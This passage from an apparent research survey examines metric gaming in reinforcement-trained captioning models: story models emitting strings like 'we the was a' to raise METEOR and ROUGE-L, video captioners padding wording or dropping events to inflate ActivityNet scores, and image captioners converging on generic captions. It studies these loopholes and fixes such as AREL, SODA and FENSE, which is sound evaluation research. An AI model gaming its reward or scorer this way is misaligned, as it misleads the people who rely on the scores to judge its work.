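The word-order penalty is also weak in that version. Text that matches in two-word runs loses 52% of $F$, while text with no two matches in a row loses 60%. With the 2005 settings, the losses would be 6% and 50%. Wang and colleagues do not state which settings they used, so these figures may not apply exactly to their scorer.

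ROUGE-L has a different weakness, which is that it allows gaps between matching words. Against the reference "we went to the beach and the water was a bit cold", the nonsense string, without its full stops, scores 0.40 because both contain the sequence "we the was a". The sensible sentence "We had a great day at the lake" describes a similar outing but scores 0.19, because it shares only two words in the same order. Almost any English story contains a few function words in a common order. The nonsense string's BLEU-4 score was zero because it contains almost no phrases that people use.

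Rennie and colleagues had trained on both metrics for COCO without reporting nonsense, although the METEOR reward lowered their other scores. The difference is probably due to the references, since people who describe a single photograph tend to name the same main objects, and a captioning model can therefore earn credit for content words too.

### Rewards that were almost always zero

The BLEU and CIDEr rewards had hardly any effect on the scores. The CIDEr score even fell slightly, from 8.7 to 8.1, when CIDEr was the reward. Strings of function words score low on both metrics, because CIDEr gives common words little weight and BLEU needs longer exact matches, but sensible stories scored low too.

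Wang and colleagues found that many stories scored close to zero on both CIDEr and BLEU-3, the three-word version of BLEU. One was a coherent story about enjoying delicious food at a restaurant. The reference for the same photographs also praised the food, but it mentioned chicken, greens and fruit and used different phrases. CIDEr averages over all five references, so a story that resembles one of them still gets a low score. If the scorer used CIDEr-D, the length penalty lowered the score further, since two stories can easily differ in length by a dozen words.

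When a sampled story and the baseline both score about zero, policy-gradient training gets almost no signal. Only stories that share a rare phrase with a reference, often by luck, score higher.

Wang and colleagues showed workers a machine-written story and a human one for the same photographs and asked which was human. Five workers judged each of 150 stories. They chose the cross-entropy model's story over the human one 22.4% of the time, the BLEU-trained model's 23.4%, and the CIDEr-trained model's only 13.8%, even though the three models had almost identical automatic scores.

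### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed metric with a reward that changes during training. Their method, AREL (Adversarial REward Learning), uses two neural networks. The story model writes the stories, and the reward model scores each sentence using the sentence and its photograph.

The two networks take turns. The reward model learns to give higher numbers to human stories and lower numbers to those of the story model. The story model then trains with REINFORCE to get higher numbers. With $R(W)$ for the reward of a story $W$, $\pi(W)$ for its probability under the story model, and $b$ for the baseline, the weight on each sampled story is

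$$R(W) - \log \pi(W) - b.$$

The middle term is larger for less probable stories, which discourages the model from concentrating on a few safe ones.

A fixed metric keeps rewarding "we the was a" however often the model writes it. AREL treats a string that the story model overuses as an example of machine writing, and the next update of the reward model lowers the string's reward.

AREL scored only slightly higher than cross-entropy on automatic metrics, with METEOR rising from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4. It improved much more in human evaluation, where workers mistook its stories for human-written ones 38.4% of the time. A standard generative adversarial network (GAN), which also trains a text generator against a network that learns to recognize machine text, reached 34.3%. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy therefore came from learning the reward adversarially rather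 than from AREL's particular formula.

In another test, workers compared AREL's stories directly with those of each of the other models. Each cell shows the percentage who preferred AREL, followed by the percentage who preferred the other model.

| AREL compared with | Relevance | Expressiveness | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7 – 25.1 | 66.1 – 18.8 | 63.9 – 20.3 |
| BLEU reward | 55.8 – 27.9 | 59.1 – 26.4 | 60.1 – 26.3 |
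| CIDEr reward | 56.1 – 28.2 | 59.1 – 26.6 | 59.5 – 24.6 |
| GAN | 52.9 – 35.8 | 48.5 – 32.2 | 49.8 – 35.8 |

AREL won every comparison, but on all three questions the CIDEr-trained model did better against AREL than the cross-entropy model did. That contradicts the ranking from the first test, so it remains unclear whether the CIDEr reward made the stories worse.

Later work found AREL's stories repetitive. *SCO-VIST* (2024) gives them 83.4 on an automatic score for avoiding repetition, compared with 95.1 and 96.1 for two other story models. *VIST-GPT* (2025) reprints an AREL story about a skateboarding trip in which three of the five sentences begin with "The man" and the last is "This is a picture of a man." Wang and colleagues had included a very similar sentence in an example of a bad story in their instructions to workers. The reward model may be part of the cause, because it scores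 each sentence separately and so can't detect when one repeats the sentence before it.

### Falling scores as a warning sign

The results for METEOR and ROUGE-L suggest a simple test for metric gaming: whether the rewarded score rises while the others fall sharply. But the result depends on which other scores are checked. When METEOR was the reward, only the scores that count longer phrases revealed the nonsense. BLEU-1 rose by 5.8 points and ROUGE-L by 0.3, because neither requires matching words to be next to each other.

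Low scores on those metrics don't prove that a text is bad, either. In *Plot and Rework* (2021), workers ranked stories from a new system, PR-VIST, above AREL's, although PR-VIST scored 7.65 on BLEU-4 and AREL scored 14.4. The METEOR-trained model's nonsense scored 6.8, almost as high as PR-VIST's stories. PR-VIST used a more varied vocabulary, which makes exact matches less likely.

When CIDEr is the reward, checking other metrics can fail to reveal gaming. Almost half of the captions from Guo and colleagues' attention model ended in fragments, but its METEOR and BLEU-4 scores rose along with its CIDEr score.

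The same thing happened in audio captioning, where a model describes a sound recording. *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System With Transfer and Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used SCST with a CIDEr reward, and every reported metric rose, including SPICE and SPIDEr. But the model now wrote captions such as "a machine is running and a in the background". Its captions contained "in the background" for 765 of the 1,045 test clips, up from 155 before reinforcement learning. Human captions contained it for only 302 clips. Scoring the end token would probably not prevent this, since a human caption can also end with that phrase.

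A metric that checks fluency can expose these faults. FENSE measures how close a caption's meaning is to the references, and lowers the score if a classifier detects a grammatical error. In *Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared captions before and after reinforcement learning. They also trained a small network to delete repeated words and stray endings. These are their results on the AudioCaps dataset.

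| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE | FENSE, fluency check off | FENSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 28.2 | 18.6 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 62.9 | 21.8 |
| After, with repetitions deleted | 82.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 63.0 | 45.8 |

BLEU-4 barely changed and SPICE fell by 2.3 points, but FENSE lost almost two thirds of its value. FENSE without its fluency check stayed the same, so the captions were about as close in meaning to the references as before. If the check removes 90% of a faulty caption's score, the figures imply that the share of faulty captions rose from about 2% to 73%.

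Through 2022, SPIDEr was the official score of the audio captioning task in DCASE, an annual sound recognition challenge. According to *Improving Audio Captioning Models with Fine-grained Audio Features, Text Embedding Supervision* (2023), the organizers switched in 2023 to SPIDEr-FL, which cuts a caption's SPIDEr score by 90% if FENSE's error classifier detects a fluency error.

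## Dense video captioning: METEOR rewards, a faulty scorer and SODA (2018–2022)

A model that captions a short clip writes one sentence about the whole clip. In dense video captioning, the model gets a longer video and must find the events, give each a start and end time, and describe each in a sentence. The standard dataset is ActivityNet Captions, whose videos last about two minutes on average. Scores for this task depend on the time spans as well as the wording, so a system has more ways to raise its score without describing the video better.

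The annual ActivityNet challenge ranked its dense captioning entries by average METEOR in 2018, 2019 and 2020, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem*. Several teams also trained their models to optimize METEOR.

### The official scorer

The challenge's scorer measures the overlap between two time spans as intersection over union (IoU), the time they share divided by the total time they cover. If a generated caption covers seconds 0 to 30 and a reference covers seconds 10 to 40, they share 20 seconds out of 40, so the IoU is 0.5.

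The scorer pairs each generated caption with every reference whose IoU with it reaches a threshold $\tau$, and then averages METEOR over all the pairs. Fujita, Hirao and colleagues (2020), in *SODA*, write this as

$$E(G,P,\tau) = \frac{\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{g\in G_{p,\tau}} f(g,p)}{\sum_{p\in P} |G_{p,\tau}|},$$

where $P$ is the set of generated captions, $G$ the set of references, $G_{p,\tau}$ the references paired with caption $p$, and $f$ the METEOR score of a pair. A caption that reaches the threshold with no reference gets a random string as its partner, which adds a pair with a score near zero. The final score is the average for thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The caption in the example counts as a match at 0.3 and 0.5 and as a miss at 0.7 and 0.9.

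The denominator is the number of pairs, not the number of references. A reference that no caption overlaps never enters the calculation, so missing an event does not lower the score.

Until November 2017 the scorer also contained a programming error. Mun, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Streamlined Dense Video Captioning* that it counted only one of a video's incorrect predictions, so hundreds of misplaced captions lowered the score no more than one did. In *Jointly Localizing and Describing Events for Dense Video Captioning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2018) reported a record METEOR of 12.96 on the test videos with a system that proposed 1,000 events per video. With the corrected scorer, the system got 6.93 on the validation videos. The two sets of videos differ, but the error probably accounts for most of the gap.

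### METEOR as the reward

Policy-gradient training reached dense captioning early. *ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* (2017) describes an entry whose METEOR score clearly rose when the team added it.

Li and colleagues used a caption score as the reward for the wording and also let it influence the choice of events. Their system learned to predict the score (METEOR, for example) that the caption for each candidate time span would get. The training target was zero for spans that did not overlap any reference event well. The system ranked the spans partly by this prediction, which favoured events it could describe in high-scoring words.

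Mun and colleagues built their system, SDVC, from three networks. One proposes candidate spans, another selects a short sequence of them (2.85 per video on average), and the last writes a caption for each, taking the earlier captions into account. Only the captioning network trains on a reward, which has one part for the single event and one for the whole video:

$$R(\hat d_n) = \big[f(\hat d_n,\tilde d_n) - f(\check d_n,\tilde d_n)\big] + \big[f(\hat D,\tilde D) - f(\check D,\tilde D)\big].$$

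Here $\hat d_n$ is the caption for the $n$th detected span, $\tilde d_n$ is the reference caption whose span overlaps that detected span most, and $\check d_n$ is the caption the model writes when given the reference span. The capital letters stand for all of a video's captions, and $f$ combines METEOR and CIDEr. SCST uses the model's greedy caption as the baseline, whereas SDVC uses the caption for the reference span. For each video, Mun and colleagues sampled 100 event sequences and wrote one greedy caption per event, so the variation between samples came from the spans, not from random word sampling.

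Reward training raised SDVC's METEOR from 6.92 to 8.82. The event-level reward alone raised it to 8.73 and the whole-video reward alone to 8.29, so adding the whole-video reward to the event-level one gained only 0.09.

Challenge teams adopted similar rewards. *Activitynet 2019 Task 3* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) used METEOR and CIDEr, while *SYSU Submission to ActivityNet Challenge 2020* (Wang, Zheng and Yu, 2020) used METEOR alone. *Team RUC AI·M3 Technical Report at Activitynet 2020 Task 2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared a METEOR reward with a CIDEr reward. The table gives METEOR scores before and after reward training, for events that people marked and for events that the system detected. The figures for Li and colleagues without the reward come from *A Better Use of Audio-Visual Cues* (Iashin and Rahtu, 2020).

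| System | Reward | METEOR, human-marked events | METEOR, detected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | caption score | 9.31 → 10.33 | 6.14 → 6.93 |
| Mun and colleagues | METEOR and CIDEr | not reported → 13.07 | 6.92 → 8.82 |
| Chen and colleagues | METEOR and CIDEr | 12.10 → 13.97 | not reported |
| Wang, Zheng and Yu | METEOR | 11.49 → 14.18 | 7.65 → 9.71 |
| Song and colleagues | METEOR | 12.42 → 14.53 | 9.39 → 10.70 |

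METEOR rose in every case, by 11% to 27%, but most of the teams published no other score to show what else changed. Wang, Zheng and Yu report BLEU-4 (2.85) and CIDEr (49.34) for their model before reward training, but only METEOR afterwards. Chen and colleagues also report only METEOR for the effect of the reward.

Chen and colleagues entered a model that described each event separately, rather than one that also used information about neighbouring events, because the challenge focused on METEOR and the separate type was faster. Before reward training, the best separate model had a METEOR score of 12.10, against 11.90 for a model that looked at preceding events. The second model had a higher CIDEr score (55.89 against 49.11), a higher BLEU-4 score and less repetition between a video's captions.

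### What happened to the other scores

Song and colleagues published the most complete comparison. These are their results for human-marked events, with CIDEr for detected events in the last column.

| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr, detected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.42 | 54.10 | 24.76 | 3.22 | 20.91 |
| CIDEr reward | 13.75 | 53.58 | 26.94 | 2.94 | 20.44 |
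| METEOR reward | 14.53 | 47.29 | 26.16 | 2.85 | 13.28 |
| Best caption from several models | 15.00 | 42.86 | 25.84 | 2.93 | 14.03 |

Using METEOR as the reward raised METEOR by 17% but lowered CIDEr by 13% on human-marked events and by 36% on detected ones. BLEU-1 rose and BLEU-4 fell. Rennie and colleagues had found a similar fall in CIDEr on COCO. The damage was far smaller than in the METEOR-trained story models.

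The CIDEr reward raised METEOR by 1.33 points but did not raise CIDEr. This may be because Song and colleagues kept the version of each captioning model with the best METEOR on the validation videos, so they could have passed over a version with a higher CIDEr score.

The last row shows that selecting captions shifted the scores in the same direction as training. The team picked one caption per event from several models' outputs, using a video-text matching model and the number of distinct words. This produced the highest METEOR in the table and the lowest CIDEr on human-marked events. A caption with more distinct words has more chances to match the reference, which helps its METEOR score because METEOR emphasizes recall.

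Longer captions would have the same effect, and the rise in BLEU-1 is consistent with them, given BLEU's brevity penalty. None of the three challenge reports gives caption lengths. The claim that reward training lengthens captions appears in a footnote to *End-to-End Dense Video Captioning with Parallel Decoding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Their system, PDVC, predicts all the events of a video at once, along with the number of events to report. They trained it with cross-entropy only, partly because reward training takes much longer and needs a more complex captioning network, and partly because it "tends to produce longer sentences with repeated phrase". For the last point they cite a study of image captioning, not a measurement on dense captions. Teng Wang, the lead author, had trained the 2020 challenge entry on METEOR.

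PDVC scored 7.50 to 8.08 METEOR on detected events, depending on the video features, which was lower than the reward-trained challenge entries. Its CIDEr was 25.87 to 28.96, about twice that of Song and colleagues' METEOR-trained model. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute these gaps to the reward alone.

### Why a higher METEOR need not mean a better caption

Iashin and Rahtu objected to comparing reward-trained systems with others on METEOR. They considered METEOR probably the best score available, but only a proxy for quality, so maximizing it directly "might not necessarily result in a better caption". They therefore listed reward-trained systems separately. Their own system, trained without a reward, had a lower METEOR score on detected events than SDVC (8.44 against 8.82), but about twice the BLEU-4 score (1.88 against 0.93).

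As evidence, they pointed to Li and colleagues' system. Removing reward training lowered its METEOR from 10.33 to 9.31 on human-marked events, while BLEU-4 rose from 1.62 to 1.71. If the reward had improved the captions generally, removing it would probably have lowered BLEU-4 too. This is suggestive at most, because BLEU-4 scores this low depend on a few chance phrase matches, and nobody asked people to compare the captions.

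An experiment on a different model shows how high captions can score on METEOR without describing the video. Iashin and Rahtu (2020), in *Multi-modal Dense Video Captioning*, trained a captioning model on random numbers in place of video features. It could learn what ActivityNet captions usually sound like, but it had no information about any particular video. On human-marked events, it scored 7.16 on METEOR, about three quarters of the 9.62 that the same model scored with real visual features. BLEU-4 separated the two models more clearly, at 0.88 and 1.84.

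In that experiment, access to the video raised METEOR by 2.46 points. Switching from cross-entropy to a METEOR reward raised the score by a similar amount, 2.11 points for Song and colleagues and 2.69 for Wang, Zheng and Yu, although the models and training data differ.

Mun and colleagues preferred METEOR because it agrees with human judges better than other scores when there are few references. As with CIDEr and SPICE, though, the evidence for that agreement came from models not trained on the metric.

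### Repeated and missing events

The official scorer had a separate weakness in how it handled the number of captions. Fujita and colleagues found that one leading system produced an average of 97 captions per video and another produced 228, while people wrote an average of 3.52 for the same videos. A list of 228 sentences is too long to be a useful summary of a two-minute video, although it could serve as a search index.

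The official scorer does not penalize missed events or repeated captions. Suppose a video has four separate events and a model describes two of them, with exact time spans and METEOR scores of 12 and 6. The official score is the average, 9. If the model lists the better caption twice, the score rises to 10. If it instead deletes the weaker caption, the score rises to 12, although the model now covers only one event.

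The corrected scorer penalizes captions in the wrong place, so Fujita and colleagues' conclusion that systems with more redundant captions have an advantage is true of only some kinds of redundancy. When Mun and colleagues captioned all 78 of their candidate events per video, only 28% of the events matched a reference on average across the four thresholds, and METEOR was 4.58. Selecting 2.85 events per video raised the share to 58% and METEOR to 6.73. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the part of PDVC that predicts the number of events, the share of matching events fell from 58% to 45% and METEOR from 7.11 to 6.62. Extra captions don't lower the score only if they overlap a reference about as well as the other captions do and are worded about as well.

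### How SODA matches captions

Fujita and colleagues designed SODA (Story Oriented Dense video cAptioning evaluation) to score a list of captions as a story. Each caption can match at most one reference, matches must follow the order of the video, and surplus captions and missed events lower the score.

SODA sorts the captions and the references by start time and looks for the set of matches with the highest total IoU. The table gives the overlaps between four references and five captions in an example from Fujita and colleagues.

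| IoU | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 | Caption 4 | Caption 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reference 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reference 3 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Reference 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **1.0** | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the official scorer would form eleven pairs from these nine items and use caption 4 three times. SODA forms only the three pairs in bold.

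It finds them by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building on the solutions of smaller ones. Let $C_{i,j}$ be the overlap between reference $i$ and caption $j$, and let $S_{i,j}$ be the best total when only the first $i$ references and the first $j$ captions are available. With no references or no captions, the total is zero. Every other entry follows from its neighbours:

$$S_{i,j} = \max\big(S_{i-1,j},\; S_{i,j-1},\; S_{i-1,j-1} + C_{i,j}\big).$$

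The three options are to leave reference $i$ unmatched, leave caption $j$ unmatched, or match the two. A match adds its score to the best total for the references before $i$ and the captions before $j$, so matches can never cross.

| Best total | Caption 1 | Captions 1–2 | Captions 1–3 | Captions 1–4 | Captions 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| References 1–2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
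| References 1–3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| References 1–4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

For all four references and the first four captions, for example, the options are 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 + 1.0. The last is the largest, so reference 4 matches caption 4. Tracing the choices back from the bottom right corner gives the other two matches. Caption 4 overlaps reference 1 better than caption 1 does, but using it there would leave no good match for reference 4. Without the rule about order, reference 2 could also match caption 3, for a total of 3.2, but then the captions would describe the second and third events in reverse order.

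### From matches to a score

With $M$ for the sum of the METEOR scores of the matched pairs, SODA calculates precision and recall and takes their harmonic mean, the F-measure:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{M}{|P|},\qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{M}{|G|},\qquad F = \frac{2M}{|P|+|G|}.$$

If each of the three matched pairs in the example has a METEOR of 12, then $M$ is 36. Precision is 36/5 = 7.2, recall is 36/4 = 9, and $F$ is 72/9 = 8. The unmatched captions, 3 and 5, lower the precision, and the unmatched reference 2 lowers the recall.

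The same formula reverses the incentives in the video with four events. The two captions with METEOR scores of 12 and 6 get an $F$ of 36/6, or 6. Listing the better caption twice leaves $M$ unchanged and lowers $F$ to 36/7, or 5.1. Deleting the weaker caption instead lowers $F$ from 6 to 24/5, or 4.8.

Fujita and colleagues tested three versions of SODA. SODA (a) averages the F-measure over the four official thresholds, and SODA (b) uses no threshold. SODA (c), which they recommended and later papers adopted, multiplies each pair's METEOR score by its IoU and chooses the matches that maximize the sum of these products. A well-worded caption for a badly placed span therefore receives only part of its METEOR score.

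### Testing SODA with more and fewer captions

In their main experiment, Fujita and colleagues scored random samples of captions from the two systems, one based on a Transformer and the other on an LSTM, an older type of network. The samples ranged from a tenth as many captions as there were references to ten times as many. They also scored the complete output. The table gives averages over five draws.

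| Number of captions | Transformer, official | Transformer, SODA (c) | LSTM, official | LSTM, SODA (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × references | 3.78 | 1.47 | 4.72 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 × references | 4.04 | 3.41 | 4.88 | 3.12 |
| Same as references | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.92 | 3.15 |
| 2 × references | 4.14 | 3.83 | 4.94 | 2.58 |
| 10 × references | 4.18 | 1.70 | 4.96 | 0.96 |
| All (228 or 97) | 4.19 | 0.63 | 4.97 | 0.71 |

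The official score rose by only 0.09 when the number of captions increased from the number of references to all 228, so the extra captions brought little gain but no penalty. SODA (c) was highest when the numbers were equal and fell by more than three quarters for the complete output. Smaller mismatches lowered it much less. The Transformer lost only 0.19 points with twice as many captions as references, and the LSTM lost only 0.03 with half as many.

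The two scores also rank the systems differently, with the official scorer favouring the LSTM throughout and SODA (c) favouring the Transformer at the correct number of captions. To test which ranking was right, Fujita and colleagues picked each system's captions that were closest to the references, and judges preferred the Transformer's for 80% of 50 videos. But the Transformer had the advantage of more than twice as many captions to pick from. SODA (c) matched the judges' preference on 76% of the videos and the official scorer on 66%, both below the 80% that always choosing the Transformer would have achieved.

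The evidence on order is stronger. For 94% of the videos, the judges preferred human captions with two neighbouring captions swapped to the same captions in reverse order. SODA's scores matched their preference on 94% of videos and the official scorer's on 72%.

### Deleting events to raise METEOR

Zhang, Song and Jin (2022), in *Unifying Event Detection and Captioning as Sequence Generation via Pre-Training*, noticed that the first event in a video usually got a better caption score than the others. They showed that they could easily raise their own system's score by editing its finished output to take advantage of this, without changing a word of any caption.

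| Edit | METEOR | CIDEr | Recall of events | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.33 | 26.92 | 59.00 | 5.29 |
| Copy the first event in 40% of videos | 7.48 | 25.94 | 59.00 | 5.04 |
| Delete 15% of later events at random | 7.44 | 27.99 | 53.75 | 5.06 |
| Both | 7.58 | 26.45 | 53.75 | 4.81 |
| Delete every event except the first | 8.52 | 14.94 | 20.63 | 2.98 |

Deleting most of the output raised METEOR the most, by 16%, even though the system then found only about a third as many of the marked events as before. Copying the first event, the kind of redundancy that had worried Fujita and colleagues, added just 0.15 points, so omission was the larger loophole in this test. CIDEr would have exposed the extreme deletion, but it rose when the researchers deleted 15% of the later events. SODA fell every time, and Zhang and colleagues made it their main measure.

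PDVC shows a milder version of the same conflict, without any deliberate editing. It uses a fixed number of learned queries to find events, and each query can produce one event. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of queries from 10 to 100, the reported events matched the references more precisely but covered fewer of them. METEOR rose from 7.11 to 7.33, while SODA fell from 5.17 to 4.59. A team tuning for the leaderboard could have chosen 100 queries in good faith.

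### A fault in the scorer and a fault in the reward

The edits exploit how the official scorer pairs and counts captions, while METEOR-rewarded training exploits how METEOR compares words. SDVC shows that training can do this without also exploiting the pairing and counting. Its reward changed only the captioning network, so the system reported the same 2.85 events per video before and after, with the same precision and recall. The whole rise in METEOR from 6.92 to 8.82 therefore came from different wording. The gains on human-marked events also suggest that wording was responsible, since the systems didn't choose those events. The reward could have affected both the wording and the choice of events only in the system of Li and colleagues, which also ranked events by their predicted caption score.

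SODA fixes the counting but does not prevent wording that games METEOR, because it still scores every match with METEOR. If reward training raised the METEOR score of every possible pair by 17% and left the events unchanged, the best matches would stay the same and SODA would also rise by 17%, whether or not the captions had become more accurate. Neither of the 2020 challenge reports gives a SODA score for its METEOR-trained model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

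Fujita and colleagues took METEOR's agreement with human judges as established and tested only whether SODA responded correctly to the number and order of captions. Neither of their two systems was trained on METEOR, and the human captions in the test of order were well written by design. A METEOR-trained captioner that described the right events in the right order, but in padded sentences, would have passed every check in their experiments.

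## Generic wording, and image-text similarity as a substitute reward (2019–2024)

A fluent, accurate caption of the right event is still of little use if it would fit hundreds of other pictures or clips equally well. Models trained on CIDEr tend to write such captions, even though CIDEr gives extra weight to rare n-grams. From 2022, researchers tried a reward that needs no reference captions, in which another neural network measures the similarity between image and caption. This made captions more specific, but models soon learned to exploit that reward too.

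### Why the common description scores best

CIDEr averages a caption's similarity to all the references, so a correct detail raises its similarity to the references that mention it and lowers its similarity to the rest. Suppose four of an image's five references read "a dog sleeps on a rug" and the fifth reads "a dog sleeps on a striped rug". As in earlier examples, "a" has a rarity of zero. The table gives the CIDEr-D score of each sentence as a candidate, first with all other n-grams equally rare and then with those containing "striped" twice as rare as the rest.

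| Rarity of n-grams with "striped" | a dog sleeps on a rug | a dog sleeps on a striped rug |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 9.42 | 7.67 |
| Twice the others | 9.01 | 6.03 |

The caption that leaves out the rug's stripes still scores higher than the one that correctly mentions them. Giving the rare word "striped" extra weight makes this worse, because it also lengthens the candidate's vector, which lowers its cosine similarity with the four references that don't mention stripes.

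Suppose the references differ only in whether they include the detail. Let $s$ be the similarity between the two sentences (0.71 in the first row, 0.50 in the second) and $q$ the share of references with the detail. Before the factor of 10, the plain caption scores $(1-q) + qs$ and the specific one scores $(1-q)s + q$, so the specific caption wins only if $q$ is more than one half. Rarity changes $s$, and therefore the size of the gain or loss, but it doesn't change this threshold.

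Real references differ in other ways too, so a word can raise the score even if fewer of them contain it. Suppose that only single words count, all are equally rare, and two of a caption's four informative words match each reference on average. Adding a fifth word then raises the expected score if more than 24% of references contain it, so one in five is still too few. If only one word in four matches, the threshold drops to 12%. But the model can also be wrong about what the video shows. If there is a 60% chance that the rug is striped, and one person in five would mention the stripes, the chance of a match with any one reference is only 12%. An adjective also breaks up longer matches such as "on a rug".

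Phan and colleagues saw this pull towards the typical caption as an advantage because they wanted "stable output around the human consensus". In *IC3*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) objected that aiming for the one caption most like a reference leaves out much of what an image shows. They sampled several captions from an existing model and had a large language model merge them into one. People rated the merged captions more helpful than those of leading models over two thirds of the time.

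### Ten samples, one caption

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, measured how much a model's captions for the same image differ from each other. Where Guo and colleagues had counted captions that were absent from the training data, Wang and Chan generated ten captions for each of 5,000 COCO test images and computed the CIDEr similarity between every pair. This gives a table of ten rows and ten columns, whose eigenvalues $e_1 \geq e_2 \geq \ldots$ show how many independent themes the captions contain. With $m$ for the number of captions, the diversity score is

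$$\text{Self-CIDEr} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{e_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{e_i}}.$$

The score is 0 if all ten captions are identical, because only one eigenvalue is above zero and the fraction is 1. The score is 1 if no two captions share an n-gram, because the eigenvalues are equal and the fraction is 1/10. The score correlated at 0.62 with crowd workers' ratings of diversity.

For a photograph of a rainy street, an attention model trained on CIDEr wrote "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas" ten times out of ten, although it sampled each word at random. Its diversity score was 0 and its average CIDEr was 147.7. Three of the five human captions mention a man putting his head out of a doorway or window, but none of the model's captions do. Only two of those three human captions use the same words for him ("his head out of a doorway"), so longer phrases about him would have matched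 at most two of the five references.

Wang and Chan then trained models on the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the CIDEr reward, with the reward weighted by $\lambda$. These are the results for one photograph of a woman playing a video game, with CIDEr averaged over the ten sampled captions.

| Training | Diversity | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.905 | 71.8 |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 5 | 0.808 | 94.4 |
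| Both, $\lambda$ = 10 | 0.513 | 120.6 |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 20 | 0.306 | 148.4 |
| CIDEr only | 0.273 | 129.6 |
| Human captions | 0.854 | not given |

They judged that $\lambda$ = 5 gave the best balance across the test set and came closest to human captions. They reasoned that the reward suppresses the wrong words a cross-entropy model sometimes samples, while the cross-entropy term keeps the model from putting all its probability on one sentence.

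The word probabilities that Rennie and colleagues printed beside their captions show how strong this concentration can be. For the white bird over water, the rise from 63% to 98% per word raises the probability of the whole nine-word caption from less than 2% to about 80%, so most random draws will produce the same sentence. Rennie and colleagues counted higher confidence as a merit of their attention models, but confidence also rose for some wrong captions. For a photograph of a red car standing in water, an ensemble of their simplest models wrote "a person on a boat in the water" after cross-entropy training, with an average probability of 43% per word. After SCST, it wrote "a man riding a boat in the water", with an average of 88%.

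In *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020) tested whether raising the temperature could restore the variety lost in SCST training. Temperature is a number that divides the model's word scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. A higher temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but they lost so much accuracy that a cross-entropy model sampled at a low temperature offered a better combination of the two. This held for every method of generating captions that they tried. CIDEr training had therefore changed which alternatives were likely, as well as sharpening the probabilities.

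A user who wants a single caption may not care about this loss. That user mainly cares whether the caption fits its image better than it fits other images.

### A smaller vocabulary

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, counted the distinct words and distinct captions that models produced for the 5,000 COCO test images. They compared publicly available models trained on a CIDEr reward with models of the same design that they trained on cross-entropy alone. They then gave each caption to an image search model and recorded how often the model ranked the right image first among the 5,000.

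| Model | Training | Different words | Different captions | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Cross-entropy | 689 | 2,845 | 110.7 | 19.0% |
| Attention | CIDEr reward | 445 | 2,524 | 117.4 | 16.3% |
| Up-Down | Cross-entropy | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 21.8% |
| Up-Down | CIDEr reward | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 21.1% |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
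| Transformer | CIDEr reward | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6% |

After cross-entropy training, the models used less than a tenth of their 9,487-word vocabulary. The CIDEr-trained models used 19% to 35% fewer words than that. The number of different captions fell much less, and only the attention model's captions became clearly worse at identifying their images. The CIDEr-trained Transformer gave four photographs the same caption. It never used the words "tied" and "docked", which would have helped to tell them apart.

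Honda and colleagues blame the training method more than the reward, and by their account any reward would shrink the vocabulary. SCST can reward only the words that the model samples, and after cross-entropy training the model already puts most of its probability on frequent words. It samples a correct word with a probability of 0.1% about once in a thousand draws. Each time it samples a frequent word instead and gets a good score, the update lowers the rare word's probability a little further.

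But the choice of reward also seems to matter. Wang and Chan also tested models with an added reward for captions that help a search model find the right image, and these kept a larger vocabulary than models trained on CIDEr alone. However, giving this reward a large weight made the models repeat distinctive words.

To reduce generic wording, Honda and colleagues retrain only the CIDEr-trained network's last layer, which turns internal features into word scores. They use one pass of cross-entropy over the human captions, which takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. For the Transformer, this raised the number of different words from 753 to 1,458 and the share of images found first from 26.6% to 30.6%. A second version, which puts more of the loss on words that the CIDEr-trained model rated unlikely, reached 1,776 words and 32.5%. These gains from retraining only the last layer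 suggest that the network's internal features still contained many of the details missing from its captions.

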